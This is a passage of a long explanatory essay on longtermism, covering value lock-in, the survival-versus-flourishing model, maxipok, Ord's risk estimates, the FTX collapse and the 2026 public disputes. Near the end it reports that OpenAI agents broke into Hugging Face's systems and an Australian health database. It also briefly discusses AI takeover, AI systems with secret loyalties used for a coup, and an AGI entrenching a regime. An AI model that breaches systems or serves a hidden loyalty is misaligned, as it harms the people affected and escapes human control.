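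The objection about missing projects therefore barely weakens Greaves and MacAskill's argument, which requires only one very good use of money, even if the idea is old. It is a stronger objection to the claim that longtermism is a new guide to action. Someone who expects dangerous AI within 30 years may already have enough reason to work on AI risk without considering the far future. Concern for the far future makes a practical difference only if it leads donors to spend more than they otherwise would, or to fund long shots that concern for living people wouldn't justify. Tarsney's small probabilities and the problem of cluelessness matter most for those long shots.

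## Is it better to aim at survival or at a better future?

Greaves and MacAskill's estimates are mostly about keeping humanity alive. But a civilisation that lasts for a billion years might be wonderful, mediocre or cruel, and an altruist who cares about the far future might do more good by improving that civilisation than by making its existence more likely. Beckstead allowed for this possibility in 2013, when he counted any lasting improvement in the world's path as a trajectory change. MacAskill has since argued that such improvements deserve about as much effort as survival.

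### Significance, persistence and contingency

In *What We Owe the Future*, his 2022 book for general readers, MacAskill judges the long-term value of a change by multiplying three factors. Significance is how much better or worse the change makes the world while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is how much it depends on a few specific actions, so a change that would soon have happened anyway scores low.

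One of his historical examples is the extinction of the glyptodonts, huge armoured relatives of the armadillo. The extinction is extremely persistent, since it began about 12,000 years ago and will probably last until the end of the universe. Its significance includes the loss of shells and meat that people could have used, and the effect on ecosystems. It was less contingent, at least on what any one hunter did, because another group could kill any animal that one group spared. To save the species, somebody would have had to promote a norm of protecting it.

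### Value lock-in

MacAskill's main worry in the book is "value lock-in", a point after which the values that guide civilisation stop changing. He compares the present to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon set. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, interprets this to mean that people today should keep those values open to change, because later generations will probably know better.

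Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent. The crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. But rulers die, and their successors want different things. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that AI could remove this limit. (Forethought is a research organisation where he is a senior research fellow.) A dominant government could proceed as follows:

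1. Train an AGI to understand a constitution and want to enforce it.
2. Give it authority over the police and the army, which might consist largely of robots.
3. Store copies in many places, so that nobody can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the working copies still have the same goals.

The government wouldn't need all of this at the start. If it were secure for ten years, it could use those years to secure the next 20, and then the next 40.

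The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill's book mixes up two processes: an immortal power taking over the world and forbidding change, and competition among many groups gradually making the "fittest" values the most common. The difference matters because stopping a would-be dictator would not stop the competition.

### Survival multiplied by flourishing

Forethought published a series of essays called "Better Futures" in August 2025. A supplement to the series, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), sets out a simple model:

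value of the future ≈ S × F

S, for "surviving", is the probability that we get through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless. F, for "flourishing", is the expected value of the future if we do. Value is measured on a scale where extinction is 0 and a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go, is 1.

As an illustration, the essays set S at 80% and F at 10%, which makes the future worth 0.08. Removing all the risk to survival would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Perfect flourishing with the same risk would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. According to Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk to survival.

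How far smaller improvements favour flourishing depends on what counts as an equal improvement:

| Equal improvement in each factor | Gain from S | Gain from F | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One percentage point | 0.001 | 0.008 | 8 |
| 1% of the gap between the factor and 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 |
| 1% of the factor's present value | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 1 |

The last row would show a tie whatever the starting figures, because multiplying either factor by 1.01 multiplies the product by 1.01. In the model, flourishing has more room to improve, since F could rise tenfold and S by only a quarter. But a donor needs to know which factor a given sum of money would raise by the larger proportion. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion would lower the risk from AI by one in 100,000, which would raise S from 80% to 80.001%. To do as much good through flourishing, the same money would have to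 raise F from 10% to 10.000125%. That is a small rise, but nobody has measured how much any sum of money changes F.

Forethought guesses that the lack of flourishing is about 100 times larger in scale than the risk to survival and 10 to 100 times more neglected, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. Multiplied together, these guesses favour work on flourishing by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Forethought claims only that work on flourishing is at least "in the same ballpark" as work on survival, because tractability is the least certain of the three guesses.

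Another of its arguments is that, if badly run worlds are more prone to catastrophe, preventing one tends to save a worse-than-average future. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that they live in the badly run world is 38/(38 + 2) = 95%. The future they save has an expected value of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% average.

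### Is a near-best future a narrow target?

The case for flourishing depends on F being low. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with little suffering and a restored natural world. They think even this might achieve only a small fraction of the value possible.

A society that survives could still fall far short of the best possible future because it stays too small. People could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on the total view a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. A society could also fall short by making moral mistakes. Digital minds may come to outnumber biological people, and society might treat them as property when they deserve better. Or it might give them all the vote, and so control of everything,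 which would be a disaster if human values matter in some special way.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several such factors, so that doing badly on one would lose most of the value. If four factors score 100% and a fifth scores 10%, the product is 10%. In their toy model, five independent factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03, while one in the top thousandth is worth about 0.48. This result depends on the factors being independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also do well on the other four.

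People who find common-sense utopia nearly ideal will reject the low figure for F. By Forethought's definition, a future worth 0.1 is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Someone who would choose common-sense utopia over such a gamble, even at much better odds, should value it much more highly. If they also expect something like it to happen, they might put F at 90%. Perfect survival would then add 0.18 and perfect flourishing only 0.08, so survival would be the larger problem.

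Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that their view isn't intuitive, but reply that moral theories on which a near-best future is easy to reach have strange implications. For example, some subtract all the bad in a future from all the good, then put an upper limit on the result. If a future contained vast amounts of both, a tiny change in the balance could turn it from no better than extinction to near-ideal.

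A participant in a *Better Futures Discussion Thread* pointed out that a future with a low F need not be miserable, since a world worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could still be far better than ours. People may also achieve a rare outcome if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers try to build them. In the same essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a minority who care about doing good could get much of what they want by trading with everybody else, although threats and extortion could undo the gains.

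### The case against maxipok

In January 2026, MacAskill and Guive Assadi used these ideas to argue against Bostrom's maxipok rule in *Beyond Existential Risk*. In their example, terrorists might soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but it would permanently lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. The expected value of the future is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 without the world government and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 with it. Maxipok recommends the world government even though its expected value is lower.

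The rule would rarely go wrong like this if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to ideal. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption "Dichotomy". Bostrom had defended a similar view by suggesting that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually approach the best path. MacAskill and Assadi answer that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. Different groups might also divide space between them. If those who use their resources well control 30% of space, the future might achieve about 30% of its potential, and a small change in their share would matter even if it prevented no catastrophe.

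In the comments on *Against Maxipok*, a summary on the EA Forum, one reader objected that Bostrom had offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb. The reader argued that one counterexample doesn't refute a rule of thumb, and that the critics hadn't shown people would do better by following another. The reader also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most harmful lock-ins would destroy over 90% of the future's value. Under Bostrom's definition, those would already be existential catastrophes. If this is right, much of the dispute is about labels, and a maxipok supporter should already be working to prevent a permanent dictatorship.

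### Can anyone steer a surviving civilisation?

Survival may still be easier to influence. Another reader noted that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. Forethought concedes that a single foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for AI safety research, whereas rules about space or the rights of AI systems usually need governments, often several.

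It replies that work on AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade ago, before researchers and new organisations made it tractable. It also expects work on survival to attract money without help from altruists, because most people care more about not being killed than about how their descendants use distant galaxies. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of all being killed.

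Maxipok's defenders can also argue that later generations will correct our mistakes, so the main thing is to make sure those generations exist. That is plausible for most laws and institutions, which people have always been able to change. MacAskill replies that AI and space settlement could end this flexibility. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, mostly through changes other than extinction or AI takeover.

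His critics doubt that anything would stay fixed for so long. One of them pointed out that even an AGI with unchanging goals would keep learning, and that new evidence could change how it understood those goals. In a reply to *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a reader argued that the power to redesign minds would make values less stable. Nobody has seen such a society, so both predictions are speculative. But preventing a bad lock-in can be worthwhile even if lock-in isn't certain.

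### Futures worse than extinction

The S × F model assumes that F is positive, but some futures could contain more suffering than happiness. Suppose a surviving civilisation has a 95% chance of a future worth 10 and a 5% chance of one worth −100. F is then 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. With S at 80%, removing all extinction risk raises the expected value of the future from 3.6 to 4.5, while halving the chance of the terrible outcome raises it to 5.8. If the chance of the terrible outcome were 10%, F would be 9 − 10 = −1, and survival would be bad in expectation.

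One of the Forum readers thought such futures very unlikely, because beings whose lives were not worth living could choose to end them. He made an exception for suffering that somebody creates deliberately as a threat. His argument is weaker for digital minds, whose owners might not give them that choice. Forethought mostly leaves these risks aside, but says they might be the top priority, depending on a person's values and on how tractable the risks are.

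### What this means for work on AI

Preventing an AI takeover usually counts as work on survival, but the long-term case for it also depends on which futures are better. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation on Earth, and that there is about an even chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe. An AI that took over would probably build a civilisation of its own. Someone who opposes a takeover for the sake of the far future must believe that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours, so they can't also claim that nobody can predict which civilisations will be better. They can still oppose a takeover for the sake of people alive today.

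In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests several kinds of work that maxipok might neglect:

- *Concentration of power.* A leader could use AI systems with secret loyalties to stage a coup. Developers could train their systems to refuse to help, and armies could buy AI from several suppliers.
- *The character of AI.* Most safety work tries to keep AI under human control or willing to accept correction. MacAskill also wants AI to have good values of its own, so that it gives its users better advice and does less damage if control fails.
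- *Digital minds.* He expects almost all future beings to be digital, and wants people to discuss their economic and political rights before habits form.
- *Space.* He would delay large claims to resources beyond the Earth, because whoever takes them first might keep them for ever.

Some of these aims conflict with preventing loss of control. An AI that acts on its own moral judgement may be harder to correct, and giving AI systems many rights too early could help them take over. A single international project might develop AI more cautiously than competing companies would, but it would concentrate power. Where nobody knows the right answer, MacAskill recommends laws that expire unless legislators renew them. He says he has not examined any of these proposals deeply, and he expects many to turn out to be misguided or even harmful.

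### Advice to donors in 2026

MacAskill has also told large donors to keep most of their money for now. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss the case for spending most of it during an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI rapidly improves AI. They think investments might have grown 10- to 100-fold by then, and donors could pay AI systems to do research that now requires scarce human experts. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a podcast from October, he and Mia Taylor add that wealthy donors should consider letting other people direct much of their giving.

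Carol N (2026) reports in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that a draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give about 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. She thought 30–50% would be better, partly because she expected the total supply of philanthropic money to grow faster than investments in AI.

This disagreement partly follows from the one about survival. A commenter on the same post noted that saving makes more sense for people who worry less about existential risk and expect to have more influence on the future once the intelligence explosion begins. The commenter wanted donors to pay for protection against nuclear war and pandemics well before AGI, because both dangers may grow as it approaches and some preparations, such as building pilot factories, take years.

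## How was longtermism presented to the public, and how was it received?

Until 2020, most people who came across the case for prioritising the far future found it in academic papers, on discussion boards or in careers advice. Ord's *The Precipice* took it to general readers in March 2020, as much of the world was locking down for Covid. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* followed in August 2022, three months before one of longtermism's largest donors went bankrupt.

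### Ord's one in six

Ord argues that humanity entered a uniquely dangerous period in July 1945, when the first atomic bomb test showed that people were gaining the power to destroy themselves. He appeals to the number of future people, but also to the harm to everyone now alive, to a duty to pass on what earlier generations built, and to the possibility that there is no other intelligent life in the universe. He says that humanity spends more each year on ice cream than on making sure its new technologies don't destroy it.

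The most quoted part of the book is a list of probabilities:

| Cause | Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI with goals that conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Man-made risks nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other damage to the environment | 1 in 1,000 for each of the three |
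| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, taken together | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

The evidence is strongest for natural extinction risks. Our species has survived for about 2,000 centuries, and a typical mammal species lasts about 10,000 centuries, which suggests a risk of around 1 in 10,000 per century. There is no comparable record for estimating the risks from new technologies.

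Ord estimated the risk from AI by multiplying two probabilities. He thought there was about a 1 in 2 chance that AI would outperform people at almost every task within the century, roughly in line with surveys of AI researchers. If that happened, he thought there was about a 1 in 5 chance that humanity would lose control of its future, though this estimate was his own judgement and lacked similar outside support.

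The total is close to what the separate figures imply. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is about 0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ ≈ 0.82, which leaves a risk of about 18%. AI accounts for more than half of this. Someone who put the AI risk at 1 in 100 and accepted the other figures would get a total of about 10%.

Ord warned that any of the figures could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three. He also assumed that people would respond to the dangers, and thought the total would be nearer 1 in 3 if nobody did. 80,000 Hours later used several of his estimates in its comparison of risks, so the two lists shouldn't count as separate evidence.

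### The launch of *What We Owe the Future*

MacAskill wanted his book to start a wider public discussion. In *Announcing What We Owe The Future*, he told other effective altruists that he hoped to use the launch to promote longtermism to journalists and other influential people. He saw the book as a complement to *The Precipice*, with more on the lock-in of values, the collapse and recovery of civilisation, and technological stagnation.

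MacAskill's public argument was much simpler than the one in his academic papers. His summary of *What We Owe the Future* starts from the idea that where people live doesn't affect how much they matter, and extends it to when they live. In the book, he imagines a hiker dropping a glass bottle on a trail. If a child will later cut herself on the pieces, the hiker's duty is the same whether that happens next week or in a hundred years.

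He also asks readers to imagine living through every human life, from the first to the last. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, then even if its population falls to a tenth of today's, 99.5% of that experience is still to come.

MacAskill said little about which of the book's proposals should come first. He later explained that he was mainly answering people who thought it was crazy to think anyone could improve the long-term future. This made the book more accessible, but some effective altruists complained that it gave outsiders a misleading impression. One wrote that the book was confused about AI risk, and that almost nobody working on the far future used its method for judging what matters.

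The campaign to promote MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* began months before publication. Organisers asked effective altruists to order early, because advance orders persuade booksellers to stock more copies and count towards the first week's sales. University groups placed large orders for their autumn reading groups, and MacAskill spoke at events where the hosts bought copies for the audience. The organisers also wanted a large first printing, since copies of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had run short at its launch in 2014. *What We Owe the Future* became a *New York Times* bestseller, though the bulk orders make its bestseller status a poor measure of how many people chose the book for themselves.

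In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander attributed the burst of publicity around the book to a well-funded and well-organised movement that had decided to make "long-termism" famous. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter as "a close match for my philosophy".

The cost of the campaign is uncertain. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, writes that MacAskill had a budget of $10 million to promote the book and paid one of several publicity firms $12,000 a month. Torres's source was someone at one of the firms. In an earlier article, Torres described the $10 million more cautiously, as a ceiling that MacAskill's team had "floated".

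A sceptical reader of that article calculated that at $12,000 a month each, nearly 140 firms would have to work for six months to spend $10 million. The campaign could still have cost that much, since advertising and free copies could have added a lot. But the $10 million was a ceiling, and nobody has published accounts that show what the campaign spent.

### What the reviewers thought

The *Guardian* ran a favourable review by Oliver Burkeman and called the book "a thrilling prescription for humanity" in the headline. Steele gave a more qualified defence in The Conversation. She thought longtermism was most useful for making people examine their reasons for choosing one good cause over another. Someone who volunteers at a local charity "for the general good", for example, may discover that they care about their own neighbours more than they had admitted. She also warned against getting carried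 away by science fiction. In her view, stronger shared institutions might prepare the world for surprises better than projects aimed at specific threats.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist sympathetic to effective altruism, reviewed *What We Owe the Future* in the magazine *Asterisk* and wrote that it had not persuaded her that any of its proposals mattered on a cosmic timescale. She accepted that conquerors, scientists and politicians had changed the world for a few hundred years, but thought MacAskill's argument needed effects that last far longer. This is the same question about persistence that Tarsney raised, and the book's historical examples don't answer it.

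A reviewer in The Philosopher had the related complaint that those examples, which range from China's Warring States period to the movement to abolish slavery, made the future seem as easy to understand as the past.

Another reviewer objected to MacAskill crediting effective altruists with warning about pandemics by 2015. Public health scholars and political leaders were already well aware of the danger, and in 2017 other organisations launched a $460 million coalition to develop vaccines for future epidemics. This weakens the claim that effective altruists saw the danger first, though they could still have helped by giving money.

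*What We Owe the Past*, in the journal *Logos*, criticised the book from the left. It called utilitarianism a philosophy of the status quo, and objected that effective altruists founded the organisations their philosophy recommends, which makes moral philosophy and business hard to tell apart.

### Do people care about the distant future?

MacAskill thought most people would find the basic idea of longtermism attractive. Around 2019, he and Aron Vallinder asked Americans with university degrees, recruited through two online survey platforms, whether people in the distant future matter just as much as people alive today. MacAskill took the answers as evidence that the claim already had broad appeal, and a reason to keep it in his tentative definition of longtermism.

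One reader doubted this. He and a colleague had run a survey on the same subject and got quite different results. He argued that people don't like to say that anyone matters less than anyone else, so they tend to agree with any statement of the form "X people matter just as much as Y people". He added that respondents also tend to agree with statements they haven't thought about before. Another reader said that even at effective altruist events he had met people who gave future generations no value at all.

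MacAskill accepted that the question probably inflated agreement. He replied that for a definition, what matters is whether people endorse the statement, even if they wouldn't act on it. That is fair for choosing a definition, but the survey can't show how much people would give up for their distant descendants.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested something closer to Parfit's comparison in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Fewer than a quarter of the American participants thought that the step from 80% to everybody was the greater loss. When the researchers told another group to assume that survivors would build a wonderful future, about three-quarters thought so. Many people who would not otherwise accept Parfit's conclusion may therefore accept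 it when they think about a good future.

### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022, Beckstead announced the FTX Future Fund, a new grantmaker for longtermist projects. He had left Open Philanthropy to run the charitable foundation of FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. MacAskill advised the fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Its areas of interest included AI, engineered diseases, relations between great powers, the governance of space, and better ways for institutions to form accurate beliefs.

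The fund's staff wanted to move quickly, so they invited anyone to apply and gave more than 100 people their own budgets for recommending grants. By the end of June, the fund had committed about $132 million through 262 grants and investments. By comparison, Open Philanthropy had granted $330 million for AI safety by 2023, over about eight years.

In September 2022, the fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to people who could change its staff's minds about AI. The staff estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070, and wanted to know if that estimate was badly wrong.

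They never finished the contest. In early November, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which didn't have it. Beckstead and his colleagues resigned on 10 November and said the fund probably couldn't honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some groups had already hired staff because they had been promised grants, and others worried that creditors would demand back grant money they had already spent. The charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism later agreed to return about $26.8 million.

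A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023. Prosecutors said he had taken more than $8 billion of customers' money, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

### Does the fraud count against the philosophy?

There is a good case that the philosophy contributed. Torres recounts that MacAskill met Bankman-Fried for lunch in 2012, became his moral adviser and encouraged him to earn money to give away. Bankman-Fried also reasoned about risk in a way that was reckless by the standards of Beckstead's dissertation. In March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. With some caveats, Bankman-Fried said he would play and keep playing.

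Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so someone who maximises expected value never stops. After ten rounds, the expected number is about 1.2, but the chance that anything is left is about one in 840. Someone who runs an exchange on this principle will probably ruin it eventually. The rule removes one of the ordinary reasons for caution, though it doesn't require anyone to steal.

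Defenders answer that the philosophy's main advocates had ruled out such conduct. MacAskill had written in *What We Owe the Future* that calculations which justify a harmful act by its good consequences are almost never correct in practice. The fraud was also a disaster by longtermists' own standards, since they lost a great deal of money and their reputation for good judgement. And Bankman-Fried may not have meant what he said about ethics. A few days after the bankruptcy, he told Piper in messages that much of it had been for show. Olessa-Daragon and Mekkaoui similarly argue that effective altruism let him hide his financial misconduct behind an appearance of virtue.

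Nobody can settle what Sam Bankman-Fried's motives were. If he was sincere, the case is a warning about using expected value reasoning to handle large sums of other people's money with very little supervision. If he wasn't, the movement was still too ready to trust a generous donor. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned several of the movement's leaders about his conduct years earlier. His motives have no bearing on whether future people matter or how likely extinction is, so the arguments about those questions are about as good as they were before FTX failed.

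### Present needs and future gains

The most common objection is that longtermists neglect people who need help now. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who studies the social harms of AI, argued in *Wired* in 2022 that effective altruists' money had drawn researchers towards imaginary future systems and away from the people AI already harms, such as badly paid data workers. Jacob Davis reported in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that, of about $840 million Coefficient Giving granted in 2025, nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks and about $150 million to global health and development.

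These figures show a clear preference in that year. But Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have since committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations over three years, an annual average ten times the 2025 figure for global health. Longtermists can also reply that an AI catastrophe or a pandemic would kill people alive now, though this is a weak defence of projects whose benefits come only in the remote future, however well it supports work on near dangers.

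A more troubling objection is that very large future gains could justify almost any present harm. On Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth ten million lives. Someone who simply added up lives might then kill a million people to achieve it. In a 2021 article, Singer warned that thinking about present problems in terms of extinction can shrink them to almost nothing while seeming to justify almost anything that helps humanity survive. He compared the danger to the way Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of history.

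Greaves and MacAskill allow for absolute prohibitions, and most longtermists would never contemplate such a killing. Someone who believes in rights that no calculation can override can fully answer the objection. A strict utilitarian can reply only that people who think they have found a case for such a killing are nearly always mistaken. This is probably true, but the reply works only if people doubt their own calculations just when the stakes seem highest.

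### A few donors and a few experts

Longtermist organisations have depended on very few donors, mainly Moskovitz, Tuna and, for less than a year, Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried's political committee also spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn's 2022 primary campaign for Congress in Oregon. Flynn, whom MIT Technology Review calls effective altruism's first political candidate, campaigned on preventing pandemics and other disasters. Many voters found his priorities far-fetched, and he lost to Andrea Salinas, who had more political experience.

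In *Democratising Risk* (2021), the existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a small and unrepresentative group had built its own values into the field. They called these values the "techno-utopian approach", a mixture of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. For example, Bostrom's definition of existential risk treats a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as a catastrophe comparable to extinction. Someone who wants humanity to survive on a modest scale may disagree.

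Cremer and Kemp also feared that officials who believed in an imminent catastrophe would resort to emergency powers and mass surveillance. They recommended that researchers study extinction separately from hopes for a technological utopia, include people with other values, and let ordinary citizens help decide which risks to accept. Cremer said that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly for fear of losing funding.

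Longtermists can fairly reply that future people can't vote and present voters may ignore them, so a citizens' assembly could give the far future too little weight. But nobody elected the philosophers to speak for future people either, and a method that lets outsiders challenge their assumptions would be useful whichever side is right. Cremer and Kemp were closer to Bostrom on surveillance than the dispute suggests, since he had warned in 2013 that fear of speculative risks could lead to oppression.

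### Transhumanism and eugenics

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres trace longtermism to a family of older movements. "TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven related movements, beginning with transhumanism and ending with effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, and that their hopes of perfecting future generations have encouraged companies to race to build AGI.

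Transhumanism has historical links to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom was a leading transhumanist, and his 2002 paper on existential risks discussed "dysgenic" pressures, meaning the possibility that less intellectually able people would have more children. He thought genetic engineering would arrive before this had much effect. In January 2023, he apologised for a racist email he had written in the 1990s. Critics often quote Beckstead's remark about saving lives in rich countries alongside these examples.

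Transhumanists reply that they want people to be free to choose enhancements, whereas eugenicists used state power to decide who could have children. Critics answer that free choices can still rest on a ranking of better and worse human beings. The history is a good reason to ask whose idea of a flourishing future longtermists have in mind. It doesn't refute the claim that extinction would be terrible, which someone can hold without wanting to enhance anybody. Ord's appeal to what we owe our ancestors, for instance, doesn't involve enhancement.

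### The dispute in 2026

Public interest in longtermism fell after FTX collapsed, then returned through the AI companies. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote online that the leading companies were gambling with human survival. Goertzel (2026) says in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that more than a hundred million people read the post within a day. Soon afterwards, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to pace the development of AI, and technology shares fell.

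The Trump administration reacted angrily. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the president called the danger from AI a hoax and the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Officials argued that slowing AI development would let China overtake the United States. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) explains why the movement made an easy target. In a 2024 survey, about 70% of its members leaned left, three-quarters were white, more than two-thirds were male, and their average age was 32.

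Some of the movement's critics think it exaggerates the danger of AI. Goertzel, an AI researcher, accepts that Coxon's fear was sincere but describes Coxon's resignation as part of a media strategy by people who had believed in AI doom for years. *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) compares AI safety research to paying drone enthusiasts to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones at people. Greenwood wants AI regulated through something like the slow, dull process that aviation experts used to write the rules for real drones.

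Coxon's warning could be true even if his friends planned the publicity. *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*, on the news site Talking Points Memo, calls the popular versions of effective altruism and longtermism absurd and treats their influence among people who fear AI as a reason for suspicion. But it denies that this makes AI safe.

Other critics take the danger from AI seriously and think the movement is too close to the companies creating it. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, also accuses effective altruists of being too willing to hand the future over to AI, and wants humanists to take the lead. On the same site, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful machines. He accepts that longtermists'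 values affect what they do.

The movement's links to the AI industry are well documented. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a reported $30 million in 2017, and Scribner cites *Time*'s finding that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to effective altruism. Neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and Olessa-Daragon and Mekkaoui cite an estimate that the sale could direct up to $156 billion to philanthropy. Torres expects much of the money to reach effective altruist causes, which would make the movement richer and give it a larger stake in a company whose products it considers dangerous.

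Davis thinks AI safety now fails the movement's own tests. He argues that the problem isn't tractable, because nobody has a reliable technical plan for making advanced AI safe, and that it can hardly be neglected when investors value Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. On neglect, he confuses money for building AI with money for preventing a catastrophe, which is a tiny fraction as large. His better point is that research meant to make models follow instructions or explain their reasoning has often made them more useful too, which has helped the companies move faster. Many effective altruists share that worry.

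Critics who think the movement is too close to the industry mostly want it to oppose the companies harder, while those who think the risk is exaggerated want less attention paid to extinction. The latter disagree about regulation. Greenwood favours ordinary rules, while the administration wants few. Sacks combines both complaints. According to Futrelle's *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (2026), Sacks accuses companies such as Anthropic of stressing safety to obtain regulations that would hurt their competitors. Futrelle criticises the movement from the left but considers this accusation a conspiracy theory.

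Some of the year's criticism has little to do with AI. *Misanthropic Altruism*, which the website Pirate Wires republished in July, objects to giving a stranger's claims the same weight as one's own daughter's. MacAskill had answered this objection in 2019 by distinguishing how much people matter from what each person owes them, so parents may still put their own children first. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, points out that effective altruists did not invent cost-effective philanthropy.

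Despite his earlier warning about extinction, Singer (2026) defends the movement in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*. He points to the lives the movement's donations have saved and says it was right about AI a decade ago. He cites recent cases in which OpenAI's agents broke into the computer systems of the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian government health database. These incidents support the claim that AI systems may not do what people want, but they are much weaker evidence that AI will cause human extinction.

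He also cites *The Economist* for the claim that most people who know effective altruism's principles support it. The magazine called the movement "this century's biggest idea" in October. But people who learn about a movement may be unusually sympathetic to it, so their support is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. The administration's campaign doesn't seem to have reassured many Americans about AI. Nolan and Forlini report a *Politico* poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

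## Did the far-future argument cause the turn to AI risk?

Effective altruists' interest in the far future and their interest in AI grew together, but it is harder to show that one caused the other, because machine learning, the movement's donors and its membership were all changing in the same years. Critics and supporters nonetheless often assume that members turned to AI because philosophers had persuaded them to care about the far future.

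### How members' opinions changed

The best record of members' opinions is the Effective Altruism Survey, which began in 2014. That year 2,408 people took part, and the organisers analysed the answers of the 813 who gave enough information and considered themselves members. For each cause, they could say only whether they supported it. Of the 813, 579 supported work on poverty and 332 supported work on AI risk.

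*The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* warns that some groups may be overrepresented. A critic pointed out in the comments that Less Wrong had advertised the survey on its main page, while Giving What We Can had not emailed it to members. Less Wrong's readers were unusually interested in AI, so the survey probably overstated support for it. The critic couldn't tell whether the survey overrepresented these readers by 5% or by a factor of three.

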